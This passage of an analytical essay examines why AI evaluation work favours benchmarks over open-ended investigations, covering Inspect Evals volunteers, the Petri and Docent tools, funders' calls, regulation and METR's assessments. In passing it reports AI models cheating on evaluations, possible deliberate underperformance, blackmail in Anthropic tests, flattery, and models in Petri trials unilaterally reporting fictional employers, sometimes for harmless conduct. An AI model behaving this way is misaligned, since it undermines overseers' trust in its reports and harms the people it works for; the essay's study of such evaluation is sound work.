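| Dataset | Questions and reference answers | Versions of one software task with different numbers of existing errors |
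| Solver | One call to the model | An agent working in a copy of the library |
| Scorer | A model compares two answers | Code detects whether the agent bypassed the check |
| Log | Individual replies and their grades | The written reasoning that led researchers to suspect laziness |
| Work left over | Checking that the score means something | Thinking of explanations, designing the next experiment and deciding when to stop |

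Most of the work in an investigation falls in the last row. Suppose a benchmark and an investigation each take 40 working days, of which software work takes 30 days for the benchmark and ten for the investigation. A framework that cuts software work by 80% shortens the benchmark to 16 days and the investigation to 32, so the investigation now takes twice as long as the benchmark.

A framework also makes a benchmark easier to display, because anyone with Inspect can rerun the code and get the score.

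More than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by November 2024, including staff at AI companies and other government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* puts the number at over 240 by about mid-2026. The suggested citation in Inspect's documentation names only the institute, so contributors who want credit have to point to the code.

### Volunteers and Inspect Evals

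Inspect Evals is the public collection of evaluations that run on Inspect. UK AISI built it with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs programmes for people entering AI safety. In *Announcing Inspect Evals* (November 2024), Allaire explained that organisations had been writing separate versions of the same benchmarks, so they duplicated work and nobody else reviewed their code.

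Arcadia Impact organised much of the work through its AI Safety Engineering Taskforce. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one project manager supervised five to ten volunteer engineers. The volunteers spent a week getting started, wrote a plan for a manager and a fellow volunteer to review, and then adapted a published benchmark to run on Inspect. The stated aims included keeping up with new benchmarks and training the volunteers.

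The taskforce was designed as a way into the field, but outsiders had trouble finding it. Joe Hardie, Arcadia's co-director, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that the first round consisted mostly of people the organisation already knew and had invited to apply. Many were experienced software engineers who were new to AI safety. Their merged contributions added to a personal connection they already had.

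Volunteers also had little say in what the tests measured. Abbas and colleagues preferred benchmarks that other researchers already cited, from major companies or academic groups, with clear scoring and earlier results for comparison. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says the project generally won't accept an evaluation that one person designed and nobody else has published or adopted. A newcomer with an original idea therefore generally had to get it published or adopted elsewhere first. An open-ended investigation would rarely qualify, because it seldom has a fixed dataset or earlier scores to match.

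Volunteers checked each other's code in pairs, and reviewers read logs to see whether a failure came from the model or from a broken tool. Each new version's result had to be within 5% of the published one. Contributors often missed this target because the original researchers hadn't reported their exact settings.

To save money, contributors often checked only part of a benchmark, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the data. Chance can then hide an error in the implementation or make a correct one look wrong. If a model's true score is 70% and the contributor runs 100 questions, a correct implementation will give a score more than five percentage points off about a quarter of the time.

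The paper lists three authors and thanks nine other people by name for advising on the project or helping to run it, but it thanks the open-source contributors only as a group. BIG-bench contributors got much more credit for a single task. However, the open-source contributors' code and the reviewers' comments on it are public, and an employer can learn more from reading them than from seeing a name in a long list of authors.

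The collection had more than 70 evaluations when Abbas and colleagues wrote and more than 90 by September 2025. Maintenance didn't keep up with this growth. In a funding proposal that autumn, Arcadia Impact reported that it had asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. Users at the British and American institutes complained of evaluations that crashed. Others kept running but gave wrong results, for example because nobody had noticed a model cheating.

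In its proposal, Arcadia attributes part of this to the original builders' incentives. Researchers often write benchmark code to produce results for a paper, and have too little reason to spend weeks testing it for others who may later use it to decide whether a model is safe to release. Arcadia was asking for $50,000, so it had an interest in describing the problem as serious. But its explanation fits what Li and colleagues heard from benchmark builders, most of whom had stopped updating their work after publication.

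### Coding agents and the end of code submissions

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals, which by then had more than 120 evaluations, stopped accepting code for new ones. Builders now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that adds a link to a public register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains the change.

Evaluations in one package have to share supporting software, so if two of them need different versions of the same library, fixing one may break the other. Separate repositories avoid this conflict. Thorough checks also took too much effort to require for every submission, so the maintainers now publish the results of most quality checks for users, and failing one doesn't block a listing.

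The announcement doesn't mention coding agents, but the contribution guide encourages people to use them, provided a person reviews and tests the code before submitting it. The guide also requires contributors to answer human reviewers themselves, which suggests that the maintainers at least anticipated AI-written replies. The project has also used language models for initial reviews, so agents may have saved some of the time they took up.

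Agents could still have contributed to the overload, because the change came after writing a plausible evaluation had become much easier. Declan, the former iOS engineer, finished a first contribution in three weeks with Claude Code. Colas, a core developer of another open-source project, Wagtail, reported that one in every two or three contributions from newcomers seemed to come from an AI agent. Wagtail may not be a close comparison, because it is web-publishing software and the contributions coincided with an annual event that encourages people to contribute to open-source projects. Inspect Evals has published no comparable figure.

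The project later restricted who could contribute code. UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026), the page for the release of 23 November, states that the maintainers accept code changes only from people they have approved. Anyone else who finds a fault should describe it and upload logs that demonstrate it. The page doesn't explain the rule or say when it began. Either a wave of careless AI-written fixes or a small staff with a long backlog would be a good reason for it.

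These changes make the project less useful to a job seeker. Until May 2026, a merged evaluation showed that an experienced reviewer had accepted the person's code. A listing on the register now shows mainly that the code meets a few technical requirements. Spence's model predicts this loss of information when a signal becomes easy to obtain, although here the maintainers lowered the standard themselves to make sharing easier. The maintainers of LM Evaluation Harness still invite code from outsiders, so job seekers can still have their work reviewed and merged there.

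### Contributors who found work

The clearest case of a volunteer getting paid work is Matt Fisher, a software engineer with 20 years of experience. Fisher joined Arcadia's taskforce as a volunteer in July 2024 and by January 2025 was its main senior engineer, on contract. Arcadia had watched Fisher work for months, so the hire resembles the end of a long, unpaid work trial more than recruitment based on a public portfolio.

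Another contractor, Alexander Putilin, was also working for Anthropic by autumn 2025. Putilin had 12 years of experience, including at Facebook, and Arcadia doesn't claim that Inspect Evals led to the Anthropic work. Jay Bailey moved in the opposite direction, leaving UK AISI to become technical lead of Inspect Evals. Sid Black of UK AISI, who praised the project in the funding proposal, is almost certainly the Sidney Black who co-wrote the EleutherAI harness paper. But Black had also led the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, which would matter much more to an employer.

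Duong, an engineer who asked for a grant to work on Inspect, listed "Build career capital" among the project's goals, along with improving the software and testing personal fit. Duong worked for seven months instead of the planned two and had 56 contributions merged. By the last update on the project's page, Duong had been unpaid for five months and was looking for long-term funding, and the page mentions no job offer.

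Only 25 of those 56 contributions went to the collection of evaluations. Duong prioritized new features and bug fixes in Inspect itself, and worked on the evaluations when stuck or short of other work. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded and that now helps develop Inspect, based two of its packages partly on Duong's code. Duong openly wanted career capital, but spent much of the time on maintenance that produced no headline score.

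No one seems to have published a count of how many contributors later found jobs in evaluation. The few known cases come mostly from a funding proposal, and the applicants had little reason to mention volunteers who looked for work and didn't find it. Employers list experience with Inspect as useful, but far more people may have learned it at work than learned it to get hired.

### Petri, Docent and the cost of investigating

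More recent tools speed up the parts of an investigation that frameworks leave to the researcher. One of them is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. The researcher writes a paragraph describing a situation, such as a user who seems to be having a manic episode and wants encouragement. An "auditor" model then invents the user and any documents or tools the scene needs, and talks to the model under test. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model scores the transcripts and picks out the worrying ones for people to read.

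Building such a test by hand used to take a lot of engineering. Anthropic estimates that a researcher can now try out an idea with minutes of hands-on work. In its first trial, the company ran 111 of these paragraphs on 14 models, and several models tried to report wrongdoing by their fictional employers. Its researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time. Models reported less often when they had less freedom to act or when the company's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. Some tried to report a company for harmless behaviour, such as putting sugar in sweets, which suggests that they were partly following a familiar story about whistleblowers.

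Anthropic also ranked the models in the same trial by averaging their scores, and reported that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the least "misaligned behavior", slightly ahead of GPT-5. It called the evaluation very provisional, warned that turning behaviour into numbers is "inherently reductive", and advised users to read the transcripts along with the scores. A user who keeps the situations and scoring rules fixed has something very close to a benchmark, though the auditor improvises each conversation.

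Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in 2026 it handed the tool to Meridian Labs so that people would trust the results as neutral. Petri came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so people in temporary posts, whom career pressure should affect most, helped build a tool that reduces the work an investigation takes. They also gained a well-known public result from it.

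A single transcript of an agent's work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so few people read many transcripts in full. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit research lab Transluce present a system that uses a language model to search transcripts for unexpected behaviour or faults in the test. They report that the analysis takes only minutes.

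One of their examples shows how investigation can correct a score. GPT-4o had solved 68.6% of the tasks in InterCode, a set of hacking challenges. Using Docent, Transluce found that the test environment lacked some software packages, and it reported that the model solved 78% once those were installed. The first score therefore understated what the model could do. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two kinds of work helped each other here.

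Transluce's Docent can also estimate how common a behaviour is. A user describes a behaviour such as cheating, the tool refines the description into detailed rules, and a language model applies them to every transcript. A precise percentage can hide disagreement about what counts as the behaviour. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce pointed out in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that even people have difficulty agreeing on what counts as sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement.

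These tools do both jobs, and which one they mainly do depends on what the user wants. The time estimates come from the developers and cover setting up tests and finding suspicious passages. Ruling out other explanations takes longer, and the AI reader may miss a behaviour that nobody thought to describe. Transluce's *Docent Agent* makes a finished investigation easier to check because the written report cites the runs behind each claim. An employer could open a few of those runs in ten minutes, which might help investigators get hired more than another guide to writing up their work would.

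### Credentials or shared code

Users' needs explain the existence of these frameworks better than contributors' careers do, since organisations don't take on the work of changing frameworks to improve a volunteer's CV. EleutherAI had a problem with scores that changed between versions of the code. Apollo Research already had its own framework and, in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, expected that moving its evaluations might take weeks and introduce new bugs. It switched after a three-month trial because building some of Inspect's features itself would have taken months. METR, which also had its own format, now runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect.

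Career incentives explain more about where some of the labour came from than about which evaluations got built. BIG-bench attracted contributors by offering authorship, and Arcadia offered engineers a way into the field. Contributors also did more to add new evaluations than to maintain existing ones, which is consistent with wanting credentials. But the maintainers asked for new evaluations and organised cohorts to produce them, so volunteers who wanted only to be helpful would have done the same work.

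Researchers could distinguish these motives better with the public record of contributions than they have with interviews. As in the Stack Overflow study, they could compare what people contributed before and after finding a job. If careers drove the work, people who found jobs should cut back more sharply on new evaluations than on small bug fixes, which bring less recognition. Researchers would have to exclude people whose new employers paid them to work on Inspect, and use only contributions made before May 2026, when the rules changed.

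Even if many volunteers wanted credentials, they had little influence over which benchmarks existed, because Inspect Evals mostly accepted tests that other people had already designed and published. The volunteers made those tests easier to run, so busy teams were more likely to choose them. Abbas and colleagues worry that a central collection could create an evaluation "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same tests and overlooks whatever those tests leave out.

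## What funders, companies and regulators ask for

Inspect Evals mostly took in benchmarks that other people had already published, and many of those people needed funding for the work. The main alternative to the career explanation is that the funders, companies and regulators who buy evaluations want numbers regardless of researchers' career incentives. We can partly test this alternative by looking at these buyers' written requirements.

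### Calls, prizes and bounties

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, and by the following July it had awarded $25 million. Every project had to produce a set of tasks and the results of running at least one agent on them. Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project. It excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of their values or alignment. The study of Kimi K2 Thinking would not have qualified, both because it examined a model's motives and because the researchers changed its experiments as they learned more.

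Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks because experts disagreed about what agents would soon be able to do, and debate was doing little to settle it. This reason had nothing to do with builders' careers. High scores were meant to make sceptics take the risks more seriously, and low scores to reassure people who expected a catastrophe soon. A test can persuade both sides if they accept it in advance. The conclusion of an investigation depends more on the investigator's judgement, which either side can reject.

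The funder also gave priority to benchmarks with high construct validity, whose hardest tasks would take a human expert at least a few hours, and on which scores would rise gradually as models improved. To get a gradual scale, it suggested two ways of turning human judgement into a score. Experts could rate how close an agent came to succeeding, from 0 to 100, or someone could help a struggling agent and count the interventions.

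Alongside its call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy issued a *Request for Proposals* for studies of AI's effects in the real world, which accepted randomised trials, surveys, interviews and collections of case studies. This second call led to $2 million in grants, less than a tenth of the money for benchmarks. Open Philanthropy told applicants to use the benchmark call if their idea fitted it, and warned that it was more likely to reject other kinds of research because it expected those proposals to vary more in how well they served its priorities.

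A funder judging unfamiliar kinds of proposals has much the same problem as an employer judging unfamiliar kinds of work. But the totals don't show how many good proposals each call received, and running agents on long tasks is expensive. Few of the suggested studies would have examined why a model behaves as it does, so the $2 million is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy would have treated a proposal for such a study.

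A participant in the online discussion *What's the deal with evals* offered a less flattering explanation, which they labelled speculation. A funder can point to a finished eval as something concrete it paid for, while theoretical research may produce nothing tangible and policy work may not change any policy. AI companies will also use the eval, which keeps the funder on good terms with them. If this is right, funders favour work with results they can show, much as job candidates do. Another participant had built eight evals without funding, mostly out of curiosity rather than to publish a paper, so some benchmarks get built without a funder or a career motive.

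Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations still funded new benchmarks, but added research on how evaluation results can mislead and on ways to give outside evaluators access to models. British and American government institutes had already used two benchmarks from the first call, LAB-Bench (biology research) and Cybench (hacking), to test models before release. One of those models had performed at or above human level in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so part of the new money was for replacement benchmarks. Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to use Inspect and preferred fine-grained scores over pass-or-fail results.

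Smaller buyers also asked mostly for work that could be scored. METR's *Bounty* offered payment for ideas, specifications and finished tasks for agents. Each task had to take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some would take more than 20. METR wanted to be confident that success or failure reflected ability and not a bug. The UK institute ran a call for evaluations of extreme risks and for software that helps agents use tools. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered $250,000 in prizes for safety benchmarks through the SafeBench competition, which accepted the alignment tests that Open Philanthropy had excluded.

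Bounties and prizes favour benchmarks, even if the buyer would value an investigation just as much, because the buyer has to describe the product in advance and check it on delivery. This is much harder to do for the discovery of something nobody has noticed yet than for a task with working scoring code.

### Thresholds, codes and official guidance

Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Many such policies take an "if-then" form, in which the company promises that if a model's capabilities cross a threshold, it will act, for instance by improving its security. Applying such a policy requires a way to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. An early version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy proposed tasks that a competent expert could finish in about two to eight hours, with the stated aim of quantifying the risk that a model could survive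 and gather resources on its own.

A threshold doesn't have to be a score, so a company's promise can also create demand for judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. A threshold of 70% on a fixed test would have left much less room for disagreement. METR made its judgement after reading a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data.

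The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, creates demand for both benchmarks and open-ended testing. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign have to define measurable levels of risk. The code's list of acceptable testing methods includes benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Companies must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, so fixed benchmarks alone are not enough, but the code leaves them a lot of freedom over how much open-ended testing to do.

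American guidance is more detailed about benchmarks. The voluntary guidance that NIST published in draft in January 2026 covers only how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST asked for comments on when such benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods, and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. The guide from NAAIMES, the international network of government bodies, also excludes most of what an investigator does, including red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results.

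NIST's wider work is some evidence that regulators want more than numbers. In a pilot study, NIST (2025) combined model tests, red-teaming and field tests, and collected judgements from experts and ordinary testers. NIST's (2026) report on monitoring AI systems after release records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, reports that NIST published a draft framework in August 2026 for organisations that want to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

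People who object to a single headline number may also respond by asking for more numbers. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton argue that accuracy is not enough to describe an agent. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, its users could learn to avoid the tasks it fails, but only if it fails the same ones each time. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They recommend running every task several times and use twelve metrics to measure reliability.

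The same researchers strongly support releasing transcripts, which would help investigators. NIST's draft calls this an emerging practice, but they want evaluators to treat it as essential for judging an agent's safety. When they had a language model check transcripts from a test of customer-service agents, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the accuracy scores hadn't revealed.

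### METR's part of a system card

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card that includes a section by METR (2026). METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a scored task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and a researcher interview. METR also concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but explicitly said it was uncertain about this.

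In the questionnaire and the interview, METR was learning from people and not following up a model's behaviour, so neither is an open-ended investigation in the sense used here. But neither produces a headline score, and METR had earlier needed evidence other than scores to decide whether it could trust its scores. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. This helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also gave METR more confidence that its measurements weren't misleading.

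METR did its work on Mythos 5.2 without payment. It wrote the first draft of the section, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

### When the numbers stop answering the question

METR became well known for its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model can complete half the time. By early 2026, this measure was becoming less useful. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks used to calculate it had taken people eight hours or less. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had led Open Philanthropy's benchmark call before joining METR, explained that METR had too few long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

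METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities were growing quickly but also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that time horizons doubled every four months on the original plot. At that pace, the interval Cotra gave covers about 15 months of progress. Longer tasks also take more expert time to build. If two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR needs 3,200 hours of their time before it tests any models.

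The update included tasks that can't be graded automatically. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, though newer models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above". Coding agents may therefore have made it much easier to build benchmarks, but not much easier to decide which ones are worth building. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

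METR has also started to assess companies using unpublished information they provide. Anthropic gave it extensive access to such information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the most important evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

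Readers who want a number will take one from an investigation if they can, and even this assessment soon became known for one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Newsroom America shortened this to say that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which leaves out the range and credits AI with the whole increase.

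METR may have taken on this work because it could no longer use the old measure to answer the question it cared about. The timing fits that explanation, which is simpler than Holmstrom's theory of career concerns. The theory might also seem to apply, since METR's staff already had jobs and a strong reputation when they took on the work. METR hasn't abandoned numbers, since it was telling job applicants in August 2026 that it wanted to run more evaluations, and faster.

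### What buyers reward, and what they leave out

*The AI Eval Political Economy*, an undated essay by Leicht from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that evaluators face pressure to produce dramatic findings about what models can do. The media like such findings, and so do developers, because a frightening capability still suggests a powerful product. It is harder to interest people in findings about what models tend to do. A headline about a model that schemes is almost as effective if the model does so in 1% of tests as in 50%, so a careful estimate of the rate attracts little extra attention.

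Leicht's complaint differs from the one about benchmarks. If Leicht is right, a single alarming transcript can please the audience as much as a score can, and buyers reward shock more than measurement. The blackmail tests of Anthropic's Claude models are a good example, because the alarming finding was much easier to report than the later discovery that one line of the prompt accounted for most of the blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1. Leicht wants more attention to models' tendencies and clearer recommendations about whether to release a model.

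Some safety researchers want outsiders to build benchmarks for tendencies such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to measure capabilities, so an outsider's capability test adds little and may help them build stronger models. They have less reason to publish a measure of flattery if flattery keeps users coming back. An outside test could change companies' behaviour, because no developer wants its model publicly ranked as the most flattering. This is a safety argument for quantitative tests that the richest buyers might never order.

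Other critics want the field to stop investing in evaluations. They argue that tests only matter if someone has the power to stop a dangerous model, and that people who could be campaigning for laws that grant that power are building tests instead. They also say outside testing leaves the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. They add that evaluators depend on the companies for access, and that many used to work for them. Defenders reply that laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now exist, and that legislators find it easier to require tests that someone already knows how to run. They also point out that in finance, too, staff move between regulators and industry because expertise is scarce.

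Evaluators who need a company's permission to publish have a reason, unrelated to careers or customers, to prefer scores to long investigations. A company can usually let an evaluator publish a score without revealing how it works, but the evidence behind a long investigation may contain the company's secrets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and their conclusions stayed the same.

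### Telling demand from career pressure

Demand from buyers should shape the work of senior, salaried teams as much as that of newcomers, whereas career pressure should be strongest among people who still need a job. The two explanations lead to different expectations in several situations:

| Situation | If buyers' demand is the main cause | If career pressure is the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
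| A builder gets a permanent job | The builder keeps making benchmarks for as long as the employer's customers want them | The builder does more investigation |
| A funder offers the same money for either form | Benchmarks become less common at every career stage | Job seekers still propose benchmarks, and established staff propose fewer |
| Employers start hiring on references alone | Little changes | Newcomers build fewer benchmarks |
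| Outsiders will never see the result | Teams use scores as often as they do in public | Teams use scores less often |

The evaluation builders in industry whom Li and colleagues interviewed published fixed benchmarks but relied on red-teaming and user logs internally. This may be slight evidence of career pressure, but demand from outsiders who want to compare models would produce the same pattern. Anthropic also builds automated tests for its own release decisions, and these do little for anyone's public portfolio.

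Open Philanthropy's money can't explain most of the growth in benchmarks. Even if every grant had been as small as $300,000, $25 million would have paid for only about 83 projects, few of which could have finished by mid-2024. Submissions to the NeurIPS benchmark track rose by 833 between 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's first call also excluded tests of refusal and fairness, which builders produced in large numbers anyway. Other organizations may have wanted those tests, or the builders may have wanted to publish papers.

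The grants also show that evaluation builders are hard to sort into those with and without career worries. One grant of about $1 million went to a Princeton project, led by an assistant professor, to build a benchmark of agents doing software engineering. Assistant professors have salaries but usually still have to earn tenure. In such a case, the funder wants a benchmark and the university probably wants publications, and the same project satisfies both.

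A funder could separate the two causes better than a survey of published work could. It could invite proposals for either a benchmark or an investigation and offer the same money for each. Among applicants who need a job, it could guarantee a random half two years of employment, whichever they choose to propose. If the guarantee didn't change what people proposed, career pressure would be a poor explanation. The funder would have to convince applicants that it valued both kinds of work, which those who had read its earlier calls might reasonably doubt.

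Demand and career pressure can also reinforce each other, because employers hire for the work their customers want. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, buyers help set the reward for scored work, and through the job market that reward also reaches people who never deal with buyers. If everyone were guaranteed a job, the job market would no longer have this effect, but salaried teams would still have to fill orders for benchmarks. If buyers stopped wanting benchmarks, the career reward for building them should eventually fall too.

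The career value of benchmark papers might fall slowly. Spence showed that employers can keep asking for a signal after it has stopped being informative, and they could also keep rewarding benchmark papers out of habit after their customers had moved on. METR's newer work is an early chance to watch for this. If more companies and governments start paying for assessments like the one at Anthropic, but evaluation teams still choose among unknown applicants by their benchmarks, demand will no longer be a good explanation for what newcomers build.
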